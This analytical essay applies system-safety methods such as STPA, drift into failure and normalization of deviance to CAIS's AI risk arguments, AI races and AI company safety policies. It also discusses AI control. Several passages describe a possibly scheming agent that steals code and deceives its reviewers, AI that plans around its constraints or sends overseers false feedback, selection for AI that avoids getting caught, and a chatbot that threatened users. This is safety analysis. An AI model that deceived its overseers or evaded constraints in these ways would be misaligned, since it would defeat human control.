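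In the same paper, Hendrycks and Mazeika measure reliability in "nines", an idea that fits badly with Leveson's. If a system succeeds with probability *p*, it has *k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*) nines, so 90 percent gives one nine and 99.99 percent gives four. They assume that an existential catastrophe occurs at random at a constant average rate. Each extra nine then cuts that rate tenfold, so civilization lasts ten times longer on average.

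The arithmetic is correct, but it requires a probability of success for the whole system. Leveson thinks such probabilities are a poor basis for safety because they tend to leave out design flaws and bad management, and STPA does not produce them. Engineers could use nines of reliability for a part they can test many times and STPA for the system around it, but the paper does not divide the work this way.

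In the Overview, Hendrycks and colleagues adapted another of Leveson's diagrams to argue that reducing risk means dealing with the whole sociotechnical system, including corporations. The surrounding text discusses safety culture and AI researchers' limited understanding of safety. It does not explain feedback or controllers' models, so readers do not learn the method behind the diagram.

The Textbook covers much more, including Rasmussen's levels and the main parts of STAMP, among them the models that operators rely on and the ways a safety structure can decay. Hendrycks also recommends a list of twelve "leverage points" by the environmental scientist Donella Meadows, who ranked ways to change a system from weakest to strongest, with adjusting numbers such as taxes near the bottom and changing the system's goal near the top. The Textbook's one short paragraph on STPA leaves out the four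 types of unsafe control action.

None of the three texts carries out an STPA. Hendrycks and Mazeika apply their vocabulary to anomaly detection and provide a form for researchers to assess their own papers, but neither exercise traces commands and feedback through an organization. The Overview includes a story that would have suited STPA well.

### An STPA of "Weak Safety Culture"

In that story, the company has a chief risk officer only because regulation requires one, and the other executives twice get their way against the officer. Between the two decisions, police arrest a hacker who used the model against a bank, and the company blocks only the kind of help he received. After the officer resigns, a more agreeable successor approves the next model, which terrorists use to steal secrets from government systems.

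**Losses.** Governments lose control of dangerous secrets, people may die when somebody uses those secrets, and banks and their customers may lose money.

Terrorists are part of the system's surroundings because the company cannot control whether they exist. The main hazard is that the public can use a model whose hacking ability exceeds what its safeguards can contain. The matching constraint is that the company must not release such a model or keep one in service.

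**Control structure.** The story has four controllers, though the last is only implied.

| Controller | What it controls | Commands | Feedback in the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | The company | Requires a chief risk officer | None mentioned |
| Chief executive and colleagues | Training and release | Approve, delay or cancel a model | The officer's warnings, limited tests, the arrest |
| Chief risk officer | The executives' plans | Signs off or refuses | Limited tests, the arrest |
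| Staff who run the safeguards | The released model and its users | Block requests, update the model | The arrest |

The board of directors does not appear at all.

**Unsafe control actions.** A full analysis would cover every command. The four types of unsafe control action apply to the executives' power to delay a release as follows.

| Type | Unsafe control action | In the story |
|---|---|---|
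| Not given | Executives release a model although tests suggest that the safeguards are too weak | Yes, twice |
| Given when it does harm | Executives delay a version with better safeguards, so the weaker one stays in use | No |
| Wrong time | Executives order a delay after attackers have already used the model | No, because they never order one |
| Wrong duration | Executives lift a delay once staff have blocked one hacker's method | Nearly: staff block the method and the company moves on |

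Readers might not think of the second row, because it does not come from the story. A rule that simply made delays easier could do harm if it also delayed repairs.

**Loss scenarios and missing feedback.** The executives take the hacker's failure as proof that the safeguards work, but nobody has measured how close he came to succeeding or how far a better hacker would have got. The company also seems to learn about him from the news of his arrest, which would mean that its own monitoring missed him or that the findings did not reach the people in the meeting.

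One executive predicts early on that researchers will have improved the safeguards by the time the model is ready. The company treats this prediction as a fact, and nobody has the job of checking before release whether it came true. The approval to train should therefore lapse unless somebody confirms that the improvement exists.

The risk officer's signature does not work as a control because a refusal to sign has no defined effect. The other executives can argue until the officer signs or wait for a successor who will. When the officer resigns, an agreement not to criticize the company keeps the public, and perhaps the regulator, from learning why. The officer's objection should therefore go to the board automatically, a resignation should trigger a report to the regulator, and no contract should forbid that report.

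Hendrycks and colleagues recommend outside testers and internal auditors. Both would help, but these recommendations do not cover what should happen when the officer refuses, as in their own story. "Weak safety culture" is a fair description of the company, but the systems-theoretic analysis gives the company's directors more to act on.

It also has clear limits. The story is a page long and makes a single point, so the missing board may be an omission from the story rather than a flaw in the company. Another analyst might draw the boundary more widely to include the government's networks, which would add a constraint, for instance that agencies should test their own defences against a model before the public can use it. STPA does not determine which boundary is right or how probable any of these scenarios is.

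### Applications to real AI systems

Dobbe has done much to bring Leveson's ideas to AI. His chapter applies seven lessons from her book to cases, mostly of harm that had already happened. One case is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud with the help of a system that classified people by risk. Many families fell into debt and lost their homes or cars.

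He checks the system against the four things a controller needs and finds that it used illegitimate inputs, had no safeguards, and didn't represent what a false accusation does to a family. If the designers had included that harm, he argues, they would have seen the need for a constraint against unjustified accusations and a proper way to appeal. The diagnosis is convincing, though made in hindsight. The authorities' first mistake may have been to treat only undetected fraud as a loss, and STPA can't correct that unless someone taking part in the analysis represents the families.

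The method is harder to apply to language models. Leveson holds that nearly all serious accidents involving software come from flawed requirements rather than coding errors, but a language model has so many uses that nobody can write out what it should do in each. Dobbe calls such models unsafe by design for this reason. That is too strong for some uses, since a company can write requirements for a model that only sorts its mail. Dobbe also admits that AI's flexibility makes controllers' models and control structures hard to specify, and suggests that trying to specify them may at least show when not to use AI.

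*AI Safety Is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a 2025 response to the International AI Safety Report, welcomes that report's mention of system safety but argues that the dominant view of AI safety is still too technical.

Mylius applied STPA to a hypothetical frontier AI system. He started from a published sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. In the sketch, an AI company lets an agent of unknown trustworthiness do research on its internal code, while other models and human reviewers check the agent's work. He listed the people, teams and programs involved, identified 18 hazards, and concentrated on the theft of confidential code. He then picked four unsafe control actions and worked out how each might occur.

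He found several kinds of causes. A safeguard might not work fully, and nobody would know because nothing confirms that it has worked. A reviewer might trust the agent too much. Staff might also detect an attempted theft but delay shutting the agent down because the research is urgent and the security team lacks the authority to insist. This last scenario closely resembles the story of the chief risk officer. He identified it through the same analysis as the software faults, whereas a purely technical review would probably have missed it.

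Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that less structured methods may miss. AI companies' published safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but he found none that describes a systematic method for identifying hazards. His evidence is only suggestive, because he had no comparison group using another method on the same system, and the sketch he improved on was not presented as complete. He accepts that other systematic methods might find the same causes.

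He proposes a better test, in which a company would assign one or two people to analyse a real system, compare their results with the risks the company already knew about, and record the cost. If they found nothing new and serious, the company would have a good reason not to go further.

He also suggests that language models could do part of the analysis, because STPA breaks a large question into many small ones. Filling in the tables would then be less work, but someone would still have to check the entries, especially if the model doing the analysis resembled the agent under suspicion.

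### Systems that plan around their constraints

Some people who work on AI alignment doubt that systems-theoretic safety applies at all to a very capable AI. Unlike a reactor, an AI system that pursues a goal and understands its constraints might treat them as obstacles and look for gaps in its operators' procedures. It might also send its overseers false feedback, so that their model of it is wrong in ways that serve its goal. A second objection is that Leveson's method is meant for systems with levels that people can tell apart, such as operators, managers and regulators, whereas a neural network is largely a single object whose inner levels nobody can yet describe or control well.

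The first doubt doesn't account for how much of STAMP is already about people, such as companies that look for loopholes in regulations and drivers who find ways to stop paying attention. Leveson's constraints are conditions that the rest of the system has to maintain whatever the controlled party wants, so they don't depend on that party accepting them. Dobbe similarly advises engineers to expect the model to fail and to judge the measures around it.

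STPA can also represent a hostile machine, because the procedure does not require the controlled process to be passive. Mylius assumed that his agent might be scheming. He listed its possible actions along with everyone else's and treated a deceived reviewer as another controller with a wrong model of the process.

STPA's four types of unsafe control action cover the ways a listed command can go wrong, but not routes to harm that are missing from the analysts' diagram. An AI system that plans better than the analysts may find such a route. An STPA of that system could still reveal missing protections, but finding no problems would be weak evidence of safety.

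This is a reason to prefer constraints that remove an option over ones that rely on detecting its misuse. If an agent has no access to a network, its overseers do not have to recognize every suspicious message it might send. They still have to worry about the people and programs that handle its output, but there are fewer of those. Removing access also makes the agent less useful, and a company in a hurry will want to restore it.

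The second doubt is harder to answer, because controlling the organization does not control what happens inside the network. One response is for alignment researchers to try to secure a single constraint, that the AI system tries to do what its operators want, while system safety deals with who the operators are, what they may ask for, and who can stop them. The company in "Weak Safety Culture" would have needed system safety even with a perfectly obedient model, since its model did what the terrorists asked.

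## AI races, production pressure and drift into failure

Controls on a dangerous system last only as long as someone keeps funding them. In the Overview, Hendrycks and colleagues explain that companies and armed forces might stop funding them because a rival that skips the controls will get ahead. Safety researchers offer another explanation, that controls wear away through small savings that seem harmless to everyone who makes them. CAIS uses both explanations, which call for different remedies.

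### The race argument

In a collective action problem, each party does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI developers are in this position. A company that tests its models thoroughly will release them later than one that does not, and may lose customers in the meantime, so even a company that wants to be careful has to hurry. Most of their evidence from the AI industry concerns Microsoft in early 2023. When it launched its AI search engine that February, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that a race was starting that day. Another executive wrote in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. Within weeks of the launch, the company's chatbot had threatened users.

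In a military example from Hendrycks and colleagues, leaders estimate that giving their weapons more autonomy carries a 10 percent chance of losing control of them, which could end in extinction. They estimate that holding back carries a 99 percent chance of losing a war. The researchers think rational leaders may accept the 10 percent risk.

Whether they would depends on how bad they think defeat is. Let *E* be how bad a leader thinks extinction would be, and *D* how bad defeat would be. If automating removes the risk of defeat, its expected cost is 0.10*E*, while the expected cost of holding back is 0.99*D*. The leader automates when

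0.99*D* > 0.10*E*, or *D* > 0.101*E*.

So a leader who considers defeat more than about a tenth as bad as extinction will automate. Many leaders probably would consider it that bad, since people at war often believe they are fighting for survival.

If a rival reasons the same way and the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one country causes extinction is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, or 19 percent. With five such countries, it is 41 percent. These totals exceed the 10 percent risk that each leader accepted because every country is also exposed to the risks the others take.

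This calculation leaves out what happens to the balance of power when both sides automate. Suppose that two countries have an even chance of winning if they make the same choice, and that a country that automates alone cuts its chance of defeat to 1 percent. Extinction counts as a loss of 100 and defeat as a loss of 30. The table shows the expected loss for the country making the choice.

| | Rival holds back | Rival automates |
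|---|---|---|
| **Country holds back** | 15.0 | 36.7 |
| **Country automates** | 10.3 | 31.2 |

In the bottom right cell, for example, the loss is 0.19 × 100 for extinction plus 0.81 × 0.5 × 30 for defeat if humanity survives. Automating gives each country a lower loss whatever its rival does. Both therefore automate and lose 31.2 each, although they would lose 15 each if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and with these odds it arises whenever the leaders put the loss from defeat between about 20 and 200. If they put it below about 18, they would hold back even if the rival automated.

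A promise to hold back is not enough, because each country would gain by breaking it. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want international agreements with verification and enforcement, regulations that hold every company to the same standard, and perhaps a single international project to develop advanced AI. They also want nuclear-armed states to confirm that only a human may decide to launch nuclear weapons.

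"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" names the failure to stop AI races as the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe. It presents this as its authors' view and gives no probabilities for races or the other sources of risk. The claim also depends on how the paper counts causes. A catastrophe that began with a race and ended with somebody misusing a leaked model would count towards races, organizational risk and malicious use. If races make every other risk worse, they may rank first in such a count even if they seldom cause a catastrophe on their own.

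The example draws on political science rather than safety engineering. For the trap, Hendrycks and colleagues cite Robert Jervis, who studied why states that want peace still arm against each other. The example assumes the 10 percent risk without explaining how the military would lose control, yet the leader's decision depends heavily on that number. A leader who believes the risk is 1 percent will automate even if defeat is only about a hundredth as bad as extinction. Safety research helps here by explaining how an organization can come to underestimate its own risk.

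### Selection among AI systems

Hendrycks and colleagues also describe competition as a form of evolution. According to the biologist Richard Lewontin, natural selection occurs wherever individuals differ, pass on their characteristics, and multiply at different rates. AI seems to meet these conditions. Many developers build different systems, they base new models on their most successful old ones, and the systems customers find most useful spread furthest.

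The Center for AI Safety expects selection to favour selfish AI systems, meaning those that gain influence at people's expense, whether or not they intend harm. For example, an AI that merely avoids getting caught breaking the law has more options than one that never breaks it, so it may earn more for its owner, who may not find out how.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the good intentions of developers "do not stand a chance" against such pressure. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 but became a "capped-profit" company in 2019 because it needed capital to keep up with richer rivals. Some of its safety-minded employees left to found Anthropic, which then decided it also had to sell products.

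Lewontin's conditions imply that some characteristics will spread, but which ones spread depends on what customers, courts and regulators reward. Hendrycks gives a counterexample in the Textbook, noting that airlines could not stay in business without a good safety record. Competition favours safety there because passengers hear about crashes and can choose another airline. The evolutionary argument is much stronger for harms that customers cannot see or that fall on other people.

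The definition of selfishness is also so broad that it includes any AI that does a job and leaves people out of work. A power loom would be selfish by that standard. Even if competition overrode developers' values, regulation could still work by changing which systems are profitable. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend regulation, so they must think it can work this way.

### How work moves towards the boundary of safety

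Jens Rasmussen, whose six levels of control the Textbook describes, had a different account of competition. His *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) pictures a workplace as a space enclosed by three boundaries. Beyond the first, work costs too much and the company fails. Beyond the second, work takes more effort than the staff can keep up. The third separates safe work from unsafe work.

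Managers ask for efficiency to avoid financial failure, and workers look for easier methods to avoid overload. Both pressures push work towards the boundary of safety. People also vary how they do their jobs as conditions change from day to day. Rasmussen compared these variations to the random movements of molecules in a gas. Under steady pressure in one direction, the variations become a systematic migration towards the boundary.

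The boundary of safety is harder to see than the other two. An accountant notices a loss and a worker notices exhaustion, but in a plant with several layers of defence, someone who breaks a rule usually sees no effect, because the other layers still work. Whether it is safe to skip a check may depend on which checks people in other departments have skipped. Rasmussen concluded that layered defences are likely to degenerate over time when pressure to save money dominates. This is a further problem for the Swiss cheese model, because a working layer can hide the decay of another.

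He illustrated this with the car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. The shipyard had added heavy equipment, lorries were overloaded, and the ferry took too many passengers, all of which made it less stable. The company had also moved the ship to Zeebrugge, where the berth was different, and was pressing the crew for time, so the docking procedure changed. People in separate departments and companies had made these decisions, and none of them could see how the decisions combined. Rasmussen thought that if the last act in such a sequence had not triggered the accident, something else probably would have later.

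He doubted that wider safety margins would solve the problem, because people tend to use them up. When cars get better brakes, for example, drivers may drive less cautiously. He accepted that a campaign for safety culture can counter the pressure to save money, but only while the campaign continues. A company that follows CAIS's advice on safety culture would therefore have to keep working on it indefinitely.

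Rasmussen preferred to make the boundary of safe operation visible and let people practise working near it. An AI company could try to do this by announcing before training which test results would stop a release. Setting these limits would be harder than marking the safe load of a ferry, since nobody knows exactly where a model becomes dangerous, but staff could at least notice when the company changed them.

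The simulations in *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* show an organization under pressure to perform better drifting as Rasmussen described. This is evidence that the theory is coherent, but it does not indicate how often real organizations drift or how many stop in time.

### Alaska Airlines Flight 261

Dekker called this movement "drift into failure" in *Why we need new accident models* and traced it in the maintenance of one aircraft screw. In 2000, an Alaska Airlines MD-80 crashed into the ocean off California after the mechanism that adjusted its tail broke. Part of the tail moved up and down on a long screw, and the thread of a single nut carried a load of about 5,000 pounds. Without enough grease, the thread would wear away.

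When the manufacturer, Douglas, launched the MD-80's predecessor, it recommended greasing the screw every 300 to 350 flight hours. The interval then grew as follows.

| Year | Flight hours between lubrications |
|---|---|
| Mid-1960s | 300–350 |
| 1985 | 700 |
| 1987 | 1,000 |
| 1991 | 1,200 |
| 1994 | 1,600 |
| 1996 | About 2,550 |

Each of the listed increases at most roughly doubled the interval, but together they made it seven or eight times as long. The airline also gradually extended the time between checks of the thread for wear, from 2,500 to about 9,550 hours, and the regulator agreed. At the last check, in 1997, the wear was exactly at the permitted limit. Mechanics measured again, got a better result, and released the plane without replacing anything.

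Dekker thinks each decision made sense to the people who made it. An airline knows immediately how much time and money it saves by greasing a screw less often, but it has no comparable measure of the safety it gives up. If the plane lands safely, the decision seems safe, and the longer interval becomes the starting point for the next extension.

He also argues that reporting near misses would have done little to prevent this. A wear check that would have been overdue in 1985 was on schedule by 1996, so there was nothing to report. Mechanics often greased the screw outdoors at night, standing in the basket of a lift truck and reaching through a panel that barely fit one hand. They did not report that either, because it was how they always did the job. Even a good reporting culture is limited by this, because people report departures from what they consider normal.

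The theory may understate the airline's responsibility, though, because a lax schedule does not explain why the maintenance fell short of even that schedule. Investigators found no evidence on the recovered screw of adequate greasing at the last interval, and it may have gone more than 5,000 hours without fresh grease.

An airline can reasonably service a part less often if experience shows that it lasts longer than engineers expected, so a longer interval is not always a sign of drift. In this case, after only a year of flights, Douglas received reports that the thread was wearing much faster than the company had predicted. The best reason to call this drift rather than learning is that the interval grew despite those reports.

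### Challenger and the normalization of deviance

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan explained why people can take part in such a process without noticing it. Through what she called the "normalization of deviance", a practice that breaks a safety norm comes to seem normal because people repeat it and no disaster follows.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes how this happened at NASA. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. Engineers had seen and openly recorded that the rings were eroding, but each safe flight made the erosion look more acceptable. The burden of proof gradually reversed. NASA had once required its engineers to show that a flight was safe, but on the night before Challenger's launch, engineers at the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, in effect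 had to show that it was unsafe. They warned that the seals could fail in the cold, and the managers overruled them.

Vaughan argued that the people who approved the launch sincerely believed it was safe. She contrasted them with "amoral calculators", who knowingly break a safety norm because they expect to gain. At AI companies, fines and lawsuits may deter amoral calculators, but they will have much less effect on managers who think they have already done enough. Such managers need someone outside their chain of command who can review the same evidence and refuse approval.

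The race argument, by contrast, is about people who weigh the risks they take. The leaders in the military example know that they are accepting a 10 percent chance of extinction. In a drifting organization, the risk may rise from 1 to 10 percent while everyone still believes it is 1 percent. The two processes can also combine, with competition creating pressure to take more risk and drift hiding the increase.

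The Overview's story about automated warfare combines conscious risk-taking with gradual drift. Military leaders insist for years that a human must stay in the loop, then gradually drop this requirement because human responses seem too slow and they do not trust their adversaries to hold back. They know that a malfunction could start a war, but they reach full automation through many small steps that nobody would have taken all at once.

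### From a drifting company to a drifting civilization

In the Textbook, Hendrycks uses Dekker's term "decrementalism" for a series of small decisions that gradually make a system less safe. He suggests that humanity as a whole could drift into an existential catastrophe in the same way, as many fairly minor events accumulate.

He describes several ways this might happen. Existing problems could grow if AI turns inequality of power into permanent totalitarian rule, or automation into a dependence so deep that people can no longer run their own affairs. Risks could also combine. In his example, the race leads to poor information security and a leaked model, which somebody then uses to release a deadly pathogen. Wars could worsen these risks, because governments facing an urgent threat might neglect AI safety and rush to give AI systems more power.

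In the Overview, Hendrycks and colleagues describe a feedback loop between AI races and organizational risk. In this loop, researchers at a hurried company with poor safety practices mistake an improvement in general abilities for an improvement in safety. Their work speeds up the development of more capable models, rivals hurry in response, and everyone has less time to learn how to control the models. The Overview also borrows Rasmussen's phrase "drift into danger" to warn that ignoring the harm AI already does could make that harm seem normal.

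The feedback loop is a good use of systems thinking because each turn makes the next more likely. The leaked model is a less convincing example of drift, since it involves only a few steps, each large enough to notice, and an analyst could draw it as an ordinary chain of events. The neglected security budget might well have resulted from drift inside the company, but Hendrycks does not say how the neglect built up or why nobody saw it.

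The idea also loses much of its usefulness when applied to a whole civilization. A ferry has a load at which it becomes unstable, and an investigator can compare its actual load with that limit. It is unclear what the corresponding limit would be for inequality or disinformation, or who could measure the distance to it. Rasmussen insisted that analysts study the control of each hazard separately, because a ferry and a chemical plant have different boundaries. He would probably have asked for separate analyses of how models leak and how militaries delegate decisions.

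Since nobody can predict every combination of events, Hendrycks thinks broad measures may do more good than ones aimed only at existential risks. This is plausible for a measure such as better information security, which helps against spies, criminals and careless employees. But if almost any social problem could contribute to drift into failure, the idea is little help in choosing which problems to work on first.

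### Disasters with and without competitors

Hendrycks and colleagues use historical disasters to support the distinction between AI races and organizational risks. They say that the Challenger and Chernobyl disasters happened with little or no competition, while competition contributed to the Ford Pinto, Bhopal and Boeing 737 MAX disasters. Comparing the pressures on each organization makes the distinction look less clear.

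| Disaster | Classification in the Overview | Pressure on the organization |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Little competition | NASA had a launch schedule that it lacked the resources to meet |
| Chernobyl | No international competition | Rasmussen blames pressure to be cost-effective |
| Ford Pinto | Competition | Ford planned the car in 25 months as imports gained buyers |
| Bhopal | Competition | The company cut maintenance and training as profits fell |
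| Boeing 737 MAX | Competition | Airbus had announced a more efficient aircraft |

Hendrycks and colleagues are right that the space race had largely faded by 1986. But the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident devoted a whole chapter of its report to pressure on the shuttle programme. One early plan had called for a launch every week. In 1985, NASA flew nine missions, which strained the system, yet it still projected 24 flights a year by 1990. NASA had set the schedule without providing the resources to meet it. Vaughan also saw this pressure as one reason people accepted the eroding seals.

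The commission also found that communication had failed, and that the officials who made the final decision did not know the recent history of the O-rings. Nor did they know that Thiokol had first advised in writing against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, or that its engineers still objected after their managers had changed their minds. The commission thought the officials would very probably not have launched if they had known all this. This finding is more hopeful than Vaughan's account, because it suggests that a rule sending engineers' objections straight to the top might have saved the crew. On her account, the officials might have read the same objections and still thought the risk acceptable, as people lower down had for years.

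Chernobyl poses a more direct problem for the Overview, because Rasmussen, its source for the idea of drifting into danger, lists Chernobyl with Bhopal and Zeebrugge among the accidents caused by pressure to save money in a competitive environment. Rasmussen also seems to go too far, since a Soviet power station had no competitors in the ordinary sense, but it did have to deliver electricity. The fatal test was planned for the daytime, but the grid controller in Kyiv asked the plant to keep generating, so the test passed to the night shift, which Hendrycks and colleagues describe as inadequately prepared.

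Hendrycks and colleagues also cite the 1979 escape of anthrax from a Soviet military laboratory at Sverdlovsk, which killed at least 66 people, as a disaster that happened without significant competition. The immediate causes were a procedural failure and poor maintenance. It is an odd example of a disaster without rivalry, because the laboratory was a military facility in the middle of the Cold War.

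Not all the cases on the other side are races either. The leak at Bhopal killed thousands and injured up to half a million more. Union Carbide's subsidiary there had neglected the plant and cut costs because its profits were falling, not because it was trying to reach the market first. An AI company running out of money might behave the same way even if it had given up trying to lead.

Ford's situation was closer to a race. It delivered the Pinto ahead of schedule with a fuel tank near the rear bumper that could explode in a collision, and a jury later held the company liable. Hendrycks and colleagues quote a favourite saying of Ford's president at the time, "Safety doesn't sell." The saying is weak evidence of what Ford's engineers knew when they placed the tank, but if that attitude guided the design, the Pinto is a case of amoral calculation, and liability is a sensible remedy.

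The 737 MAX is the best example of competition leading to drift. Barkett and colleagues say Boeing responded to Airbus by fitting larger engines to an old design, because a new aircraft would have taken longer and cost more. Boeing also wanted regulators to certify the plane as a version of the existing 737 so that airlines could avoid expensive simulator training for their pilots. The new engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down. The software was at first a minor system for rare situations. Boeing later gave it more authority and let it depend on a single sensor, and somebody judged each change acceptable.

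These cases all involve production pressure, the demand for more output than the available time and money safely allow. This pressure can come from competitors, but also from governments, budgets, published schedules and customers who need electricity. The Overview's examples show that disasters can happen without a rival company or state, but not that organizations fail in this way without such pressure.

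One of CAIS's remedies, a single international project, would end the race between its members, but it could still have a deadline, a budget and politicians who had promised results. NASA was a public agency with no American rival in human spaceflight, and it still set itself a schedule it could not safely keep. An international AI project would need an independent body with the power to stop work, just as a company would.

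Still, races deserve separate treatment because a rival makes production pressure much harder to relieve. NASA could have flown fewer missions if Congress and the White House had agreed. A company in an AI race can slow down, but it cannot make its competitors do the same, and it may believe that they will take its place. Production pressure belongs in both of the Overview's categories, but the difficulty of relieving it unilaterally is specific to races.

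### Whether AI companies are drifting

In September 2026, Barkett and colleagues published what they believe is the first sustained application of Vaughan's theory to leading AI companies. They look for four mechanisms that they also find in earlier disasters.

| Mechanism | Evidence from AI companies |
|---|---|
| Production pressure | Companies compete with one another while the United States competes with China |
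| False assurance from past success | Companies treat good test results and uneventful releases as evidence of safety |
| Structural secrecy, in which the way an organization divides its work keeps warnings from the people who decide | Safety researchers have resigned, saying that products came first |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Companies write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies |

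The comparison with Boeing is strongest for oversight. Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis for the Federal Aviation Administration, and agency managers overruled engineers who raised concerns. Barkett and colleagues think AI regulators are in a worse position, because people learn to assess the most advanced systems mainly by building them. Each year of progress may therefore widen the gap between what companies and outsiders know. They also note that Boeing had five decades of experience with the 737, while no leading AI laboratory is much more than a decade old.

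They conclude that a company can complete every safety process and still drift into failure, because drift happens through those processes. They want safety staff to report to people who are not responsible for release dates, companies to answer formal objections in writing, and each stage of a release to require new evidence of safety. A company that goes ahead with a release unless somebody proves it dangerous has reversed the burden of proof, as NASA did.

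Barkett and colleagues' evidence that drift is already happening is much weaker than their case for these safeguards. They chose Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that the cases do not show how often drift ends in failure. Many organizations with tight schedules and good past results never have a disaster. Barkett and colleagues even classify Three Mile Island as a case of normalized workarounds, although Perrow had attributed it to complexity and tight coupling. The two explanations are compatible, but if nearly every accident can count as drift, finding signs of drift at an AI company is not very informative.

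They acknowledge the central difficulty, which is that resignations, revised safety policies and the gap between test results and real safety fit the theory but also fit a company that is learning under difficult conditions. A rule may change because it was badly written, or because researchers now understand the danger better. They also note that AI companies discuss these risks far more openly than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage, although knowing about drift does not necessarily stop it.

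They propose a partial test. If a company is learning, its safety policies should change when it gets new information about safety. If it is normalizing deviance, its policies should loosen after competitive events, such as a rival's release. Researchers could collect every published version of these policies and compare their dates with the dates of both kinds of event. By this test, the Alaska Airlines case would look like drift, because the maintenance interval kept growing after reports of fast wear.

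AI policies will be harder to classify, because a rival's release of a better model is a competitive event that may also reveal something new about what such models can do. There are also few revisions to study, and a single permissive change would show almost nothing. If permissive changes were equally likely to follow either kind of event, five in a row would follow competitive ones about 3 percent of the time.

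In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The change came in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets its safety commitments. According to Semafor's report, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This appears to follow the race argument that if a company pauses while it is level with its rivals, they may overtake it and build the dangerous systems anyway.

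This looks more like normalization than learning by the test that Barkett and colleagues propose, since the new condition concerns competitors and not safety. But it does not look much like drift, because the people Vaughan described failed to notice that their standards had moved. Anthropic changed its rule openly, in writing and in one large step, which is closer to the choice a leader makes in the military example.

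The old pledge was to hold back whatever the rival did, which has the highest expected loss in the table if the rival presses on. The new condition avoids that position but makes restraint least likely when companies are close together, which is also when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. It still allows some pauses, and Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer, as it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). A longer pause would be easier to keep if its competitors were bound by the same rule and someone outside the companies could check that they were following it.

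## How an accident could grow into a catastrophe

Competition and drift can make an accident more likely, but they do not explain how large it becomes. The gas leak at Bhopal killed thousands of people, but it stayed in and around one city. An AI accident would have to spread much further to endanger humanity.

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg) divides the problem of extinction into three questions: how a disaster starts doing damage, how it reaches global scale, and how it reaches everyone. People can prevent it from starting, respond before it becomes global, or be resilient enough that humanity survives it. Perrow, Reason and Leveson worked mainly on how accidents start and how they get past the people nearby. CAIS therefore needs other ideas to explain how an accident could reach global scale, and its texts provide equations for risk, a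 warning about rare events, and several routes to disaster.

### The risk equation and the ability to cope

In their 2022 paper, Hendrycks and Mazeika break down the risk from a hazard as follows:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability.

"Hazard" here means how severe and how common the danger is. Exposure is how far people or property come into contact with it, and vulnerability is how easily it damages them. A chemical company can reduce the hazard by using a less dangerous chemical, exposure by building its plant far from any town, and vulnerability by giving its workers protective clothing. The equation is more a checklist than a calculation, because the multiplication signs only indicate that the factors interact.

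The Textbook first defines risk as probability times severity, added up over all hazards. A volcano that often erupts in an empty region poses little risk, and so does a dormant one near a city. Hendrycks then also multiplies by exposure and vulnerability. On a wet floor, exposure depends on how many people cross it, probability on how slippery it is, severity on how hard the surface is, and vulnerability on how brittle people's bones are. He also warns against reading too much into an alarming demonstration. An AI system may be able to seize control of critical infrastructure, but the risk also depends on how likely it is to try.

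Both texts then suggest dividing by the "ability to cope", the capacity to recover from harm. For example, better medical care shortens recovery after a fall. Hendrycks and Mazeika write that if people lose control of a strong AI system, their ability to cope may be zero, and that the risk of a permanent catastrophe is "limitlessly great". The Textbook calls this a risk of ruin and describes it as astronomically large or infinite.

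Dividing by zero makes the risk of any unrecoverable event infinite, which is a poor way to express a sound idea. It implies that an event with a one in ten chance is no worse than one with a one in a billion chance, and that a company that makes the first event a thousand times less likely has not reduced the risk. An event can be permanent and still carry a finite risk. People wear seat belts to lower their chance of dying, even though death is permanent. Hendrycks himself suggests making catastrophic risks negligible, for instance by keeping the chance of an existential catastrophe below 0.01 percent per century, which makes sense only if such risks are finite.

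Whether people could cope with a runaway AI system depends on their precautions as well as on the system itself, so the answer may change. In the Overview, Hendrycks and colleagues want countries including the United States, Britain and China to build a shared off-switch that could rapidly deactivate AI systems around the world. The switch would be useless against a copy running on unmonitored hardware, and they accept that it would require much more monitoring than exists now.

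### Nines of reliability

CAIS's other measure, "nines of reliability", does distinguish a small chance of ruin from a large one. It is the number *k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*) mentioned earlier, where *p* is the chance of avoiding failure, and it shows differences that are easy to miss in percentages. Raising reliability from 50 to 75 percent halves the failures, while raising it from 99 to 99.9 percent removes nine tenths of them, even though the increase looks much smaller.

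If an event from which humanity could not recover has a chance *q* of happening each year, the average wait for it is 1/*q* years, and the chance of getting through a century without it is (1 − *q*)¹⁰⁰.

| Yearly chance of the event | Nines per year | Average wait | Chance of getting through a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 100 years | 37% |
| 0.1% | 3 | 1,000 years | 90% |
| 0.01% | 4 | 10,000 years | 99% |

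The average wait is misleadingly reassuring because a few very long waits pull it up. In the top row, the event has a 50% chance of happening within 69 years.

A number of nines also means little without a time period. The Textbook's goal of 0.01 percent per century is four nines per century but six nines per year. According to Hendrycks and Mazeika, some estimates in 2022 put existential risk from AI at a single-digit percentage over the next century, so reaching the goal would take two or three more nines. Nines also leave out severity. A game-playing program and a self-driving car may each get 999 out of 1,000 decisions right, but only the car's error is likely to kill someone.

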